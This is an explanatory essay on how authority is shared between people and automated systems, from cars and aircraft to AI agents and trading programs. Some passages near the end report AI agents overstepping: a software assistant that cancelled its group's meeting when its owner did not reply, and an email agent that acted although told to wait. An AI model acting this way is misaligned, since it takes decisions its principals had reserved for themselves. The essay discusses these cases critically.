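ExxonMobil applied this to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out a whole repair (C4), but it works under supervision (A3) because a bad repair can corrupt other data. Each of its component agents is only C3, so assessing them one at a time would have understated what the system can do. The other system answers engineers' questions from about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3), but it only gives advice (A2) because nobody can check its answers against an independent record, and installing a wrongly sized part in a well is hard to undo.

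Keeping the scales separate means that installing a better model raises only the first number. Someone still has to decide to raise the second.

### Autonomy and reach

Permission also depends on what the machine can touch. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep Feng and colleagues' levels for autonomy and add a scale for what they call agency, meaning the tools and data an agent may use. "Reach" is a plainer word for it. The five levels are:

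1. working only on the material it is given;
2. using safe local tools, such as a program that checks forms for missing fields;
3. reading outside sources without changing them;
4. making changes that are cheap to reverse, such as drafts;
5. making changes that are costly to reverse, such as payments and final submissions.

Approving an action does not change whether people can reverse it. For example, a payment is just as hard to recover when a manager has approved it.

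Safin and Balta argue that the more an agent works alone, the less reach it should have, because people have fewer chances to correct it. An agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries can run almost unattended, while one that can alter official records should work on command. A designer can reduce reach by removing a tool, restricting what the tool accepts, or having the agent write drafts that take effect only later. An email folder that keeps deleted messages for 30 days has much the same effect, since it turns a level 5 deletion into a level 4 one.

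One of Safin and Balta's examples is a public agency's system for reading incoming documents and emailing them to the right department. At first, an expert approved each dispatch. As the classifier improved, the designers dropped that step and sent the expert only the items it classified with low confidence. Safin and Balta count the emails as reversible because recipients can spot a misdirected one. That seems generous for a document containing personal data, since the wrong department will already have read it.

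### Scoring a task with the delegation matrix

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a framework for teams that work with AI, offers the most explicit method for choosing a level. The team scores four things:

- **Structure:** how well defined the inputs and the expected output are.
- **Verifiability:** how easily someone can check the output.
- **Cost of error:** what a mistake would do.
- **Demonstrated capability:** how well the AI has done this type of task so far, from unproven through emerging and established to mature.

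The scores determine which of four tiers applies. In tier 1 a person does the work with the AI's help. In tier 2 the AI does it and a person reviews everything before delivery. In tier 3 people check only a sample after delivery, alongside automatic checks. In tier 4 the AI works within set limits, and people handle exceptions and audit it periodically.

| Structure, verifiability, capability | Low cost of error | Medium | High |
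|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| High, high, established | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| High, medium, established | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | 2 | 1 | No AI |
| Structure or verifiability low | 1 | 1 | No AI |
| Capability unproven | 1 (pilot) | 1 (pilot) | No AI |

Suppose a company wants an agent to delete newsletters from a shared inbox. Structure is high because a list of senders defines what counts as a newsletter. Verifiability is also high because a program can compare each deletion with the list. The cost of error is low while the mail system keeps deleted messages for 30 days. The team rates the agent's capability as established after several months of reviewed work on this inbox. The second row gives tier 3, so the agent deletes by itself and people check a sample of the deletions. Bara recommends checking 20% at first.

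Changing the scores changes the tier:

| Change | Effect on the scores | New tier |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's record gets longer and stays good | Capability becomes mature | 4 |
| The mail system stops keeping deleted messages, and some newsletters contain renewal notices | Cost of error becomes medium | 2 |
| The company asks it to delete anything "unimportant" | Structure and verifiability become low, capability unproven | 1 |
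| The company asks it to delete expired contracts, which a court might later want | Cost of error becomes high, capability unproven | No AI |

The agent's good record with newsletters does not count in the last two rows, because under Bara's rule an AI starts as unproven on every new type of task. Matching senders against a list shows very little about whether an agent can judge importance. A task may even count as a new type when only the load changes. Yue's agent, for example, did well on her small test inbox but not on her main one.

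The rule creates a circular problem for high-stakes tasks. Under the matrix, an unproven AI can't do these tasks, but it can become proven only by doing them. A team could let the AI practise on copies of old cases, where mistakes do no harm. The team would then have to show that the copies resemble the real work.

The matrix also omits seven of the 36 possible combinations of structure, verifiability and capability, including high structure, high verifiability and emerging capability. In Bara's own example, an invented software team puts its user documentation in tier 2, although the matrix places it in tier 1. The documentation then needs heavy revision, and the team moves it to tier 1.

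### Raising and lowering authority

Bara lets an AI gain authority slowly but lose it quickly. The AI must spend at least three work cycles in tier 1, five in tier 2 and eight in tier 3 before moving up from each, so with two-week cycles it would take at least 32 weeks to reach tier 4. It must also keep its error rate below a threshold and make no critical errors, and the team must have enough people to do the checks that the new tier requires.

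A critical error, two consecutive cycles above the error threshold, or a shortage of reviewers immediately moves the AI to a lower tier. Any team member can also lower the tier without approval. It makes sense for lowering a tier to be easier than raising one, because teams under pressure tend to delegate more and more, and lowering a tier by mistake usually only adds some review. These rules apply between cycles of work. A driver taking over from a self-driving car needs different arrangements, because authority has to move within seconds.

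The number of outputs people check matters more than the number of cycles. If they check *n* randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose the newsletter agent deletes 100 messages per cycle and people check 20 of them at random. After eight cycles without an error, they have checked 160 messages, and the agent could still be wrong nearly 2% of the time. That error rate is probably acceptable for newsletters but not for invoices.

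Small samples often miss errors. In a hypothetical example, Bara's team checks two of five AI-written software tests and finds both correct, but one of the other three is faulty. A random sample of two would miss a single faulty test 60% of the time.

### The dispute over whether levels predict anything

The original hope was that a designer could look up a level of automation and learn how people would perform at it. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, lost faith in this over two decades of simulator research. They describe the change in a talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018).

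Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, from the same year, examines the 18 experiments behind the lumberjack effect. Only four used anyone other than students, and only two of those clearly tested professionals on work like their own. The air traffic controllers in one showed no effect on any measure. The airline pilots in the other did better with more automation in routine conditions, but that study didn't measure how they coped without it.

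Jamieson and Skraaning also report that practitioners had tried levels of automation and given them up. Several airlines wrote policies around a fixed hierarchy of levels, then found that pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that do not form a hierarchy. The airlines rewrote the policies to let pilots choose the combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

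Jamieson and Skraaning also based their doubts on their own experiment, later published in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator, with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on how crews handled failures did not appear.

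Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation was a computer system that guided crews through procedures, and it never failed. A valve in the plant failed instead, and a system that helps people handle faults might well improve how they deal with one. The experiment did not measure routine performance. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did fit the prediction.

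Those are good objections to the experiment, but evidence from professionals is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. A designer should therefore treat the lumberjack effect as a reason to test what happens when the automation fails, with the people who will use it, but the effect is not strong enough to settle the level of automation in advance.

Kaber defended levels of automation while conceding that the experiments conflict. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argued that levels are convenient, that the car industry has adopted them, and that researchers should not discard them without a replacement. Kaber proposed more detailed levels that describe how people respond at each one. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will fix a concept that has predicted so little in 65 years. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*,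 partly sided with Kaber, arguing that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address the concerns about its use in design.

John Lee, who studies how people use automation, objected that levels of automation describe a system from only one perspective, "who does what". EE World quotes Lee as saying that "considering multiple perspectives may be more effective" than refining that one. In Kaber's summary, Lee wants designers to map the whole network of people and machines around a system, because automated cars, for example, also compete with each other for space on the road. Cummings sees no use for levels beyond classifying systems, and would start from the type of thinking and the uncertainty that a task involves. Sheridan, who co-wrote the first scale, now doubts that function allocation can become a science, and expects the design of large systems to remain mostly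 a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

### Where scales are still useful, and how far anyone has tested them

Most of these critics object to using levels to make predictions, but levels have several uses that don't involve prediction. Kaber says the original scales belong in the concept phase, when designers are listing possible arrangements, and recommends other methods for later stages. Lawmakers can also use levels as thresholds. The European policy think tank interface notes that the UK's Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the occupant to manufacturers or software developers once a vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy.

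Organisations also use levels to sort agents by risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter governance at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own five levels and relates them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten.

Anyone who cites a level of autonomy has to name the scale, because the same number means different things on different scales. At level 3, Sheridan and Verplank's computer only shortens a list of options, while an SAE car drives itself and Bara's AI delivers work that nobody has reviewed. Even within one scale, a higher level can bring less power to act. Under Zheng and colleagues' definitions, an A1 system carries out small tasks on command, while an A2 system may only advise.

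The frameworks from 2026 have had little testing. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use at one company but do not compare errors or incidents with and without the framework. Safin and Balta apply theirs to two public-sector examples and leave measurement to future work. Bara uses a fictional team and describes the thresholds as informed estimates. The matrix also assumes that someone hands over a task and gets back a result, which does not fit a long conversation in which a person and an AI develop a plan together.

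Comparing results across studies will also be difficult. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that researchers still have no standard definition of an agent. An organisation can at least test its own scoring by having two reviewers score the same tasks separately. If they often arrive at different tiers, the scores depend too much on the reviewer to be used for deciding what a machine may do.

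## Deciding who acts when the person is late or wrong

Giving a person authority over a decision does not settle what the machine should do if that person fails to act, or acts dangerously. Suppose a driver is looking at a phone when the car ahead brakes hard. The car's computer could sound an alarm or apply the brakes itself. Now suppose an attentive driver starts to move into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The computer could warn the driver, make the steering wheel harder to turn, or ignore the steering altogether. In the first case, a computer that brakes is acting without the driver's instruction, while one that blocks the steering in the second is acting against the driver's wishes.

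### The principle that people keep final authority

David Woods (1989) and Charles Billings (1997) held that a person must keep final authority over the machine. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calls this principle reasonable, partly on grounds of reliability. If a computer can decide when to take over, operators may have to watch it constantly for mistakes on top of their other work. Read strictly, the principle rules out level 6 and above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At level 6, the machine acts unless someone vetoes the action in time.

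In 1988, William Rouse, an engineer who worked on computer aids for pilots, objected that people need help most when they are overloaded, which is also when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Someone with enough time to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task without it.

The same principle appears in the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances." In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) note that if the human must always be in control, a car is not allowed to brake by itself. They argue that whether people should have final authority depends on the context, and they use probability to compare the alternatives.

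### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

Their model of the braking case has three steps:

1. The computer judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe.
2. If it judges the situation unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking.
3. If it detects no braking, it either warns the driver or brakes, depending on the design.

Both judgements can be wrong. In the expression P("unsafe"|unsafe), the word in quotation marks is the computer's judgement and the word after the bar is the truth, so the expression means the chance that the computer recognises a real danger. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two judgements fail independently, which allows them to multiply the probabilities. When the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing, automatic braking prevents the accident with probability

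P("unsafe"|unsafe) × P("no action"|no action)

A warning works only if the driver also responds to it, so its chance of success is

P("unsafe"|unsafe) × P("no action"|no action) × P(driver responds|warning)

Suppose the computer is right 99% of the time in both judgements and drivers respond properly to 80% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents about 98% of the accidents (0.99 × 0.99), and a warning prevents about 78% (0.98 × 0.8). These figures are invented, but a warning can never prevent more accidents than braking, because drivers can't respond properly to more than 100% of warnings. The model assumes that the automatic brakes work whenever the computer applies them.

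False alarms are a reason to have the computer warn the driver rather than brake on its own. When the road is safe and the driver is rightly doing nothing, the computer intervenes by mistake with probability P("unsafe"|safe) × P("no action"|no action). This probability is the same for both designs, but a false warning is annoying, while a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

The computer could also fail to detect that the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, because a car can easily sense whether someone is pressing the brake pedal.

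### When a warning is better

Inagaki and Sheridan do not put a price on each kind of error, but adding prices shows when a warning is the better choice. Let an accident cost *L*, a false braking *B* and a false warning *W*. Let *d* be the chance that the computer responds to a real emergency (0.98 above) and *r* the chance that the driver responds to a warning. Replacing automatic braking with a warning causes *d*(1 − *r*) more accidents per emergency, but saves *B* − *W* on every false alarm. The warning is therefore better if

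false alarms × (*B* − *W*) > emergencies × *d*(1 − *r*) × *L*

Suppose the computer assesses the traffic 100,000 times while the driver is not braking. Ten of these are real emergencies, and it mistakes safe traffic for unsafe once in 1,000 times. It will raise about 99 false alarms. Using warnings instead of braking would lead to about two more accidents, so a warning is better only if a false braking costs at least a fiftieth as much as an accident, after subtracting the cost of a false warning. The threshold moves as the assumptions change:

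| Assumption | False alarms | Extra accidents with warnings | Warning is better if *B* − *W* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 99 | 2.0 | 1/50 of an accident |
| The computer misjudges safe traffic once in 100 times | 990 | 2.0 | 1/500 |
| Drivers respond to 95% of warnings | 99 | 0.5 | 1/200 |
| Drivers respond to only 50% of warnings | 99 | 4.9 | 1/20 |

The second and fourth rows tend to occur together, because people stop responding to a system that often warns them for nothing. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reports that pilots quickly learn to "tune out" such warnings. A poor detector can therefore make both designs bad, and the remedy is a better detector.

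A system can reduce false alarms by collecting more information before judging. But as Inagaki and Sheridan point out, a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic braking doesn't need to allow time for the driver to respond, though it still has to begin while the car has room to stop.

People can also come to depend on warnings. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment in which 20 students drove with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. It alerted them whenever that car braked too hard for the system to handle. After seven correct alerts in a row, the experimenters withheld one, and the students took significantly longer to brake.

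A design can combine both approaches by warning first and braking only if the driver does not respond. Inagaki and a colleague used simulations to compare this design with one that only warned and one that warned and braked at the same moment. The warning-only design led to significantly more accidents than either of the others. The simulated drivers had become less vigilant during long uneventful periods, so they needed time to work out what was happening.

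### Blocking a lane change

To stop a dangerous lane change, the computer must first infer that the driver intends to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check whether the lane is clear. Inagaki and Sheridan compare three responses: a warning; "soft protection", which makes the wheel stiffer but lets the driver overcome it with more force; and "hard protection", which ignores the driver's steering for a while.

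Intentions are harder to detect than braking, so suppose the computer recognises 90% of intended lane changes and 99% of unsafe lanes. Suppose also that 80% of drivers give up the manoeuvre after a warning and 90% after feeling the stiffer wheel. The chances of preventing an accident are then:

| Response | Calculation | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.8 | 71% |
| Soft protection | 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 | 80% |
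| Hard protection | 0.9 × 0.99 | 89% |

Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it does the most harm when the computer wrongly treats a clear lane as occupied. A driver who gets a false warning can ignore it, and one who feels the wheel stiffen can push harder. Under hard protection, the driver cannot change lanes, even to avoid an obstacle the computer has missed.

In driving-simulator experiments in 2007 and 2008, Inagaki and colleagues found that drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so drivers might accept hard protection even less on real roads. Inagaki and Sheridan favour soft protection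 as a compromise because the machine can take authority but the driver can take it back.

### Rejecting a takeoff

In the braking and lane-change cases, the designer chooses one arrangement and keeps it, but sometimes the better choice changes within seconds. When an engine fails during takeoff, the pilot must either stop on the runway or continue and make an emergency landing. The choice depends on a speed called V1, which the crew calculates beforehand from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1 but continue once it has reached that speed, because it may no longer be able to stop before the end of the runway. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to act.

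Inagaki modelled this decision in a paper published in 2000. The alert may be false. The pilot may judge it correctly, misjudge it or hesitate, and a hesitating pilot may either trust the alert by default or distrust it. An unnecessary stop, an unnecessary takeoff and running off the end of the runway each have a cost. Inagaki then compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when an automatic system does:

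| When the alert comes | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Well below V1 | The pilot |
| Near V1, when a pilot who does not hesitate can still begin to stop in time | Depends on the situation |
| Closer to V1, when only the automatic system could begin in time | Depends on the situation |
| So close to V1 that neither could begin in time | The automatic system |

At low speed, the pilot's advantage is probably that they can recognise a false alert. At V1, hesitation does the most harm, and continuing the takeoff is simply the right action. Inagaki concluded that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The proof holds only under the model's assumptions, but it shows that no single way of assigning the decision is best throughout a takeoff, even though the task stays the same.

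Clearer messages can provide some of the benefit of giving the computer authority. Whether an "engine failure" message means abort or continue depends on whether the aircraft has reached V1, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. In the model, replacing it with "go" or "abort" made the pilot as good as the automatic system in the last phase. In a flight simulator test by Inagaki and colleagues, the new messages helped people decide correctly. Some aircraft still ran off the runway when the pilot had full authority, but none did when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff.

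### Automatic recovery on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the last factor in the braking model is zero. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that the rate of these accidents had not changed despite the addition of many warning systems.

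The US Air Force therefore adopted an automatic ground collision avoidance system. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, predicts its path and checks whether that path hits the ground. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

The timing rule came from flight tests. Test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Their anxiety ratings showed whether they had acted earlier or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still miss the ground. An earlier recovery would be a nuisance. Errors in the map, the position and the predicted path must all fit within those 1.5 seconds. *Nuisance-free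 Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that researchers agree an acceptable intervention should be "timely and aggressive".

The rule also solves much of the detection problem in Inagaki and Sheridan's model. The system waits until a conscious, attentive pilot would already have pulled up, so the lack of a response is a fairly reliable sign that the pilot will not act. Waiting also leaves less of the flight path to predict, which makes the estimate of danger more accurate. A warning issued that late would be useless because hardly anyone could respond to it.

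The designers of an Air Force collision avoidance system ranked doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing a collision third. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to win their trust. Pilots' trust affects safety as well as comfort, because they can switch the system off.

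The right to override it was harder to settle. The test team at first let pilots override the recovery completely. A document from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, one of the testers, as saying that the aircraft lost hundreds of feet of height because of a 0.3-second override, and that the team concluded total override would mean less protection. Lockheed Martin says the system still has an override function.

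Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in Air Force magazine, describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when its automatic ground collision avoidance system recovered it. Earlier tests had included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since it entered service in 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither source gives the number of unnecessary recoveries or of crashes that the system failed to prevent. The US Navy will begin installing it on two of its aircraft types, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

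Lyons and colleagues also see a risk that pilots who trust the system too much will fly more dangerously. Two arrows on the pilot's display come together as an automatic recovery approaches. The arrows help the pilot anticipate the recovery, but they could also help a pilot fly closer to the ground.

### Collision advisories and the Überlingen accident

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that helps prevent mid-air collisions. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, and if another one comes too close, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. The instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should respond within five seconds. TCAS does not move the controls, so the pilots have full authority to ignore it. They sometimes have reason to, because its advice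 can be unnecessary.

On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, then told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

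The braking model allows for a driver who ignores a warning, but not for one who receives two opposite instructions. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. International rules at the time were not clear enough about which instruction took priority, and authorities later stated explicitly that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller disagrees. Pilots kept their authority but now knew in advance which instruction to follow. Airbus also developed an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS instruction itself, though pilots can still disconnect it.

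### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air flight that was climbing normally. The crew corrected it more than 20 times with switches on the control column, but MCAS started again a few seconds after each correction. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. A similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people on 10 March 2019.

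In the model's terms, MCAS classified a safe situation as unsafe based on data from one sensor. It also did not stop when the pilots resisted. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted such automatic nose-down movements, but Boeing bypassed that feature for MCAS.

Pilots could disable MCAS with two cut-off switches, so they formally had final authority. But they had to recognise the problem in time to use it, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. US congressional investigators reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never pushes harder than the pilot can counter with the column.

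### What separated the successful design from the others

| | F-16 ground avoidance | TCAS in 2002 | MCAS before the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Flies the recovery and hands back control | Tells the pilots what to do | Pushes the nose down |
| Evidence it uses | Position, predicted path and terrain map, with an allowance for errors | Signals from the other aircraft | One sensor |
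| When it intervenes | At the last moment, after an attentive pilot would have acted | Early enough for the pilots to respond | Whenever the sensor reads too high |
| What happens if the pilot disagrees | The pilot can override it | The pilot can ignore it | It starts again after each correction |

Pilots could overrule the machine in all three designs, so final human authority does not explain the different results. The F-16 system relied on good evidence, acted only when the pilot had almost certainly failed to respond, and stopped as soon as the danger had passed. MCAS met none of these conditions. TCAS relied on good evidence and gave correct instructions at Überlingen, but the crew had no clear rule for choosing between it and the controller.

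Three cases cannot prove a general rule, and keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground is an easier problem than most. The ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and pilots almost never want to hit it. Designers of a machine that overrides a doctor or a trader could seldom be as sure of what the person would want.

### Adaptive automation

Inagaki's takeoff result is an example of adaptive automation, in which authority over a function moves between person and machine as conditions change. According to Inagaki, Rouse traced the idea to a 1974 US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The researchers found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable actions that conflicted with each other. They began to ask why a function should belong permanently to either the pilot or the computer when both could often perform it.

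A designer has to choose what triggers the change:

- **Events.** The machine takes over when something specific happens, such as an engine failure near V1. This is the easiest trigger to build, but it takes no account of how busy a particular person is.
- **Measurements.** The machine monitors the person's performance, heart rate or pupils. This suits individuals better, but some people dislike being monitored, and a drop in performance may show up only after they needed help.
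- **Models.** The machine predicts when the person will be overloaded. It can then act earlier, if the prediction is good.

Experiments give conflicting results on whether the person or the machine should start the change. In one that Inagaki reviews, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to use automation. In another, the computer's timing seemed better when the workload rose suddenly. In a third, tired people were less likely to switch on the automation even when they were supposed to, which supports Rouse's objection.

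Switching control too often causes problems of its own. When researchers switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, very short cycles disrupted performance. People may also lose track of what the machine is set to do. Before an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people, the pilot had accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing. The pilot kept pushing the nose down to land. The autopilot corrected for this as a disturbance by pushing the nose up, and both pushed harder in response to each other.

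### AI agents whose owners do not answer

Computer scientists use the term adjustable autonomy for software agents that change how much they decide for themselves, usually by passing a decision to a person. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that developers of today's AI agents should draw on this work. An agent must choose whether to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control. For example, a personal assistant might move a routine appointment by itself but ask before cancelling an important meeting. The agent must also allow for slow replies and actions that may already be under way when the reply arrives.

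Asking does not settle what happens if nobody replies. Inagaki's 2005 paper has an example from driving. A car is keeping itself in its lane, and the computer notices that the driver has not steered for some time. It wants to give the steering back, and the wording of its message determines what silence means:

| Level | What the computer tells the driver | If the driver does not answer |
|---|---|---|
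| 4 | The driver seems bored | The computer keeps steering |
| 5 | It offers to hand over the steering | The computer keeps steering |
| 6 | It will hand over in a few seconds | The driver has to steer, ready or not |
| 7 | It has just handed over | The driver already has to steer |
| 8 or higher | Nothing | The driver may believe that the computer is still steering |

At level 6, a sleeping driver would end up in charge of the car. The arrangement that protects an unconscious F-16 pilot is dangerous here because the machine is handing control to the person instead of taking it.

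Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied this problem with software assistants that helped a research group with its daily activities. One early assistant cancelled the group's weekly meeting because its owner did not reply by a deadline and it had to decide alone. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Scerri and colleagues therefore replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. An assistant might ask its owner, wait, postpone the meeting once to gain time, ask again and only then decide. It chooses the best sequence by weighing the quality of each party's decisions against the disruption that delay causes everyone else.

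A similar calculation works for a modern agent that monitors a company's computers. Suppose it detects a suspicious login at two in the morning and estimates a 30% chance of an attack. It messages the engineer on call, who does not answer. If the login is an attack, waiting until morning will cost £50,000. Locking the account would stop the attack but cost £500 if the user is genuine. Erasing the computer would also stop the attack, but it would destroy work worth £100,000 whether or not the login is an attack.

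| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Wait until morning | 0.3 × £50,000 = £15,000 |
| Lock the account | 0.7 × £500 = £350 |
| Erase the computer | £100,000 |

The agent should lock the account, keep trying to reach someone and leave the computer alone. Locking is the better choice if the chance of an attack is above about 1%, so the agent's estimate can be badly wrong without changing the answer. Actions that people can easily reverse often have this advantage, and they also give the engineer time to wake up and decide the rest.

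The comparison is less reliable when it depends on a precise estimate from the agent. Inagaki and Sheridan's model multiplies two judgements that fail independently, as they can in a car with separate sensors for the road and the brake pedal. An AI agent may judge both the danger and its owner's wishes from the same text, so one misunderstanding can make both judgements wrong. Mirsky and colleagues note that passing the decision to someone else fails if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

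Low expected harm also does not give an agent permission to act. The company has to decide beforehand that the agent may lock accounts when nobody replies. Mirsky and colleagues likewise hold that an agent should respect the limits its user has chosen. Silence cannot count as approval if law or principle reserves the decision for a person, or if the owner has told the agent to wait. Summer Yue had told her agent to wait before acting on her emails, and a delay would have done no harm. The agent should have left the emails alone for as long as she took to answer.

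## Setting limits and stops for decisions too fast to review

If a company allows its monitoring agent to lock accounts when nobody answers, the engineer on call makes no decision at two in the morning. The company made it earlier, when it wrote the rule. Decisions that come too fast for anyone to review have to work this way. People use their judgement beforehand, to settle what the machine may do, how much of it, and what will make it stop. They can set permissions, cap the size and rate of actions, and give a named person a stop to use without asking anyone. Two other controls work even when nobody is watching:

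- **Automatic pauses.** Activity halts when some measurement crosses a threshold.
- **A safe state.** The machine falls back to a condition that does little harm. For a self-driving car this may be a standstill, and for a trading program it usually means cancelling open orders and sending no new ones.

Financial markets have used all of these for years, and regulators have investigated the failures in detail. The futures industry trade association FIA (2015) describes two common caps. A maximum order size blocks a mistaken order large enough to disrupt the market. A maximum intraday position limits how much a firm can accumulate during a day. A program that sends a million small orders by mistake would satisfy the first cap, so only the second would stop it.

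### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by roughly 1,000 points, then its largest fall within a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. Their staff published their findings on 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

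The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

1. At 2:32 pm an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume that had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time it took.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They keep only small holdings, so they soon sold them on, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
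3. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts trade in a minute, a 9% rule sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, the rule sells 4,500, although no new buyers have arrived.
4. Offers to buy ran out. They had stood at about 100,000 contracts that morning, but fell to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later.
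5. At 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, and the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds.

The figures for offers to buy come from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation. Berman also found that the number of offers close to the current price had stayed steady for most of the afternoon, so a person watching only those offers would have seen little sign of trouble.

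The pause was designed to stop a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Duffy (2010), who ran the exchange's parent company, CME, told the US Senate that the market reopened at 1056.75 and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, but it is long enough to interrupt a chain of automatic sales and let new buyers place orders. The timing suggests that the pause worked, though nobody can know what prices would have done without it. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon closed, but that the number of orders waiting on each side stayed much lower than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the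 pause had worked well, but that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

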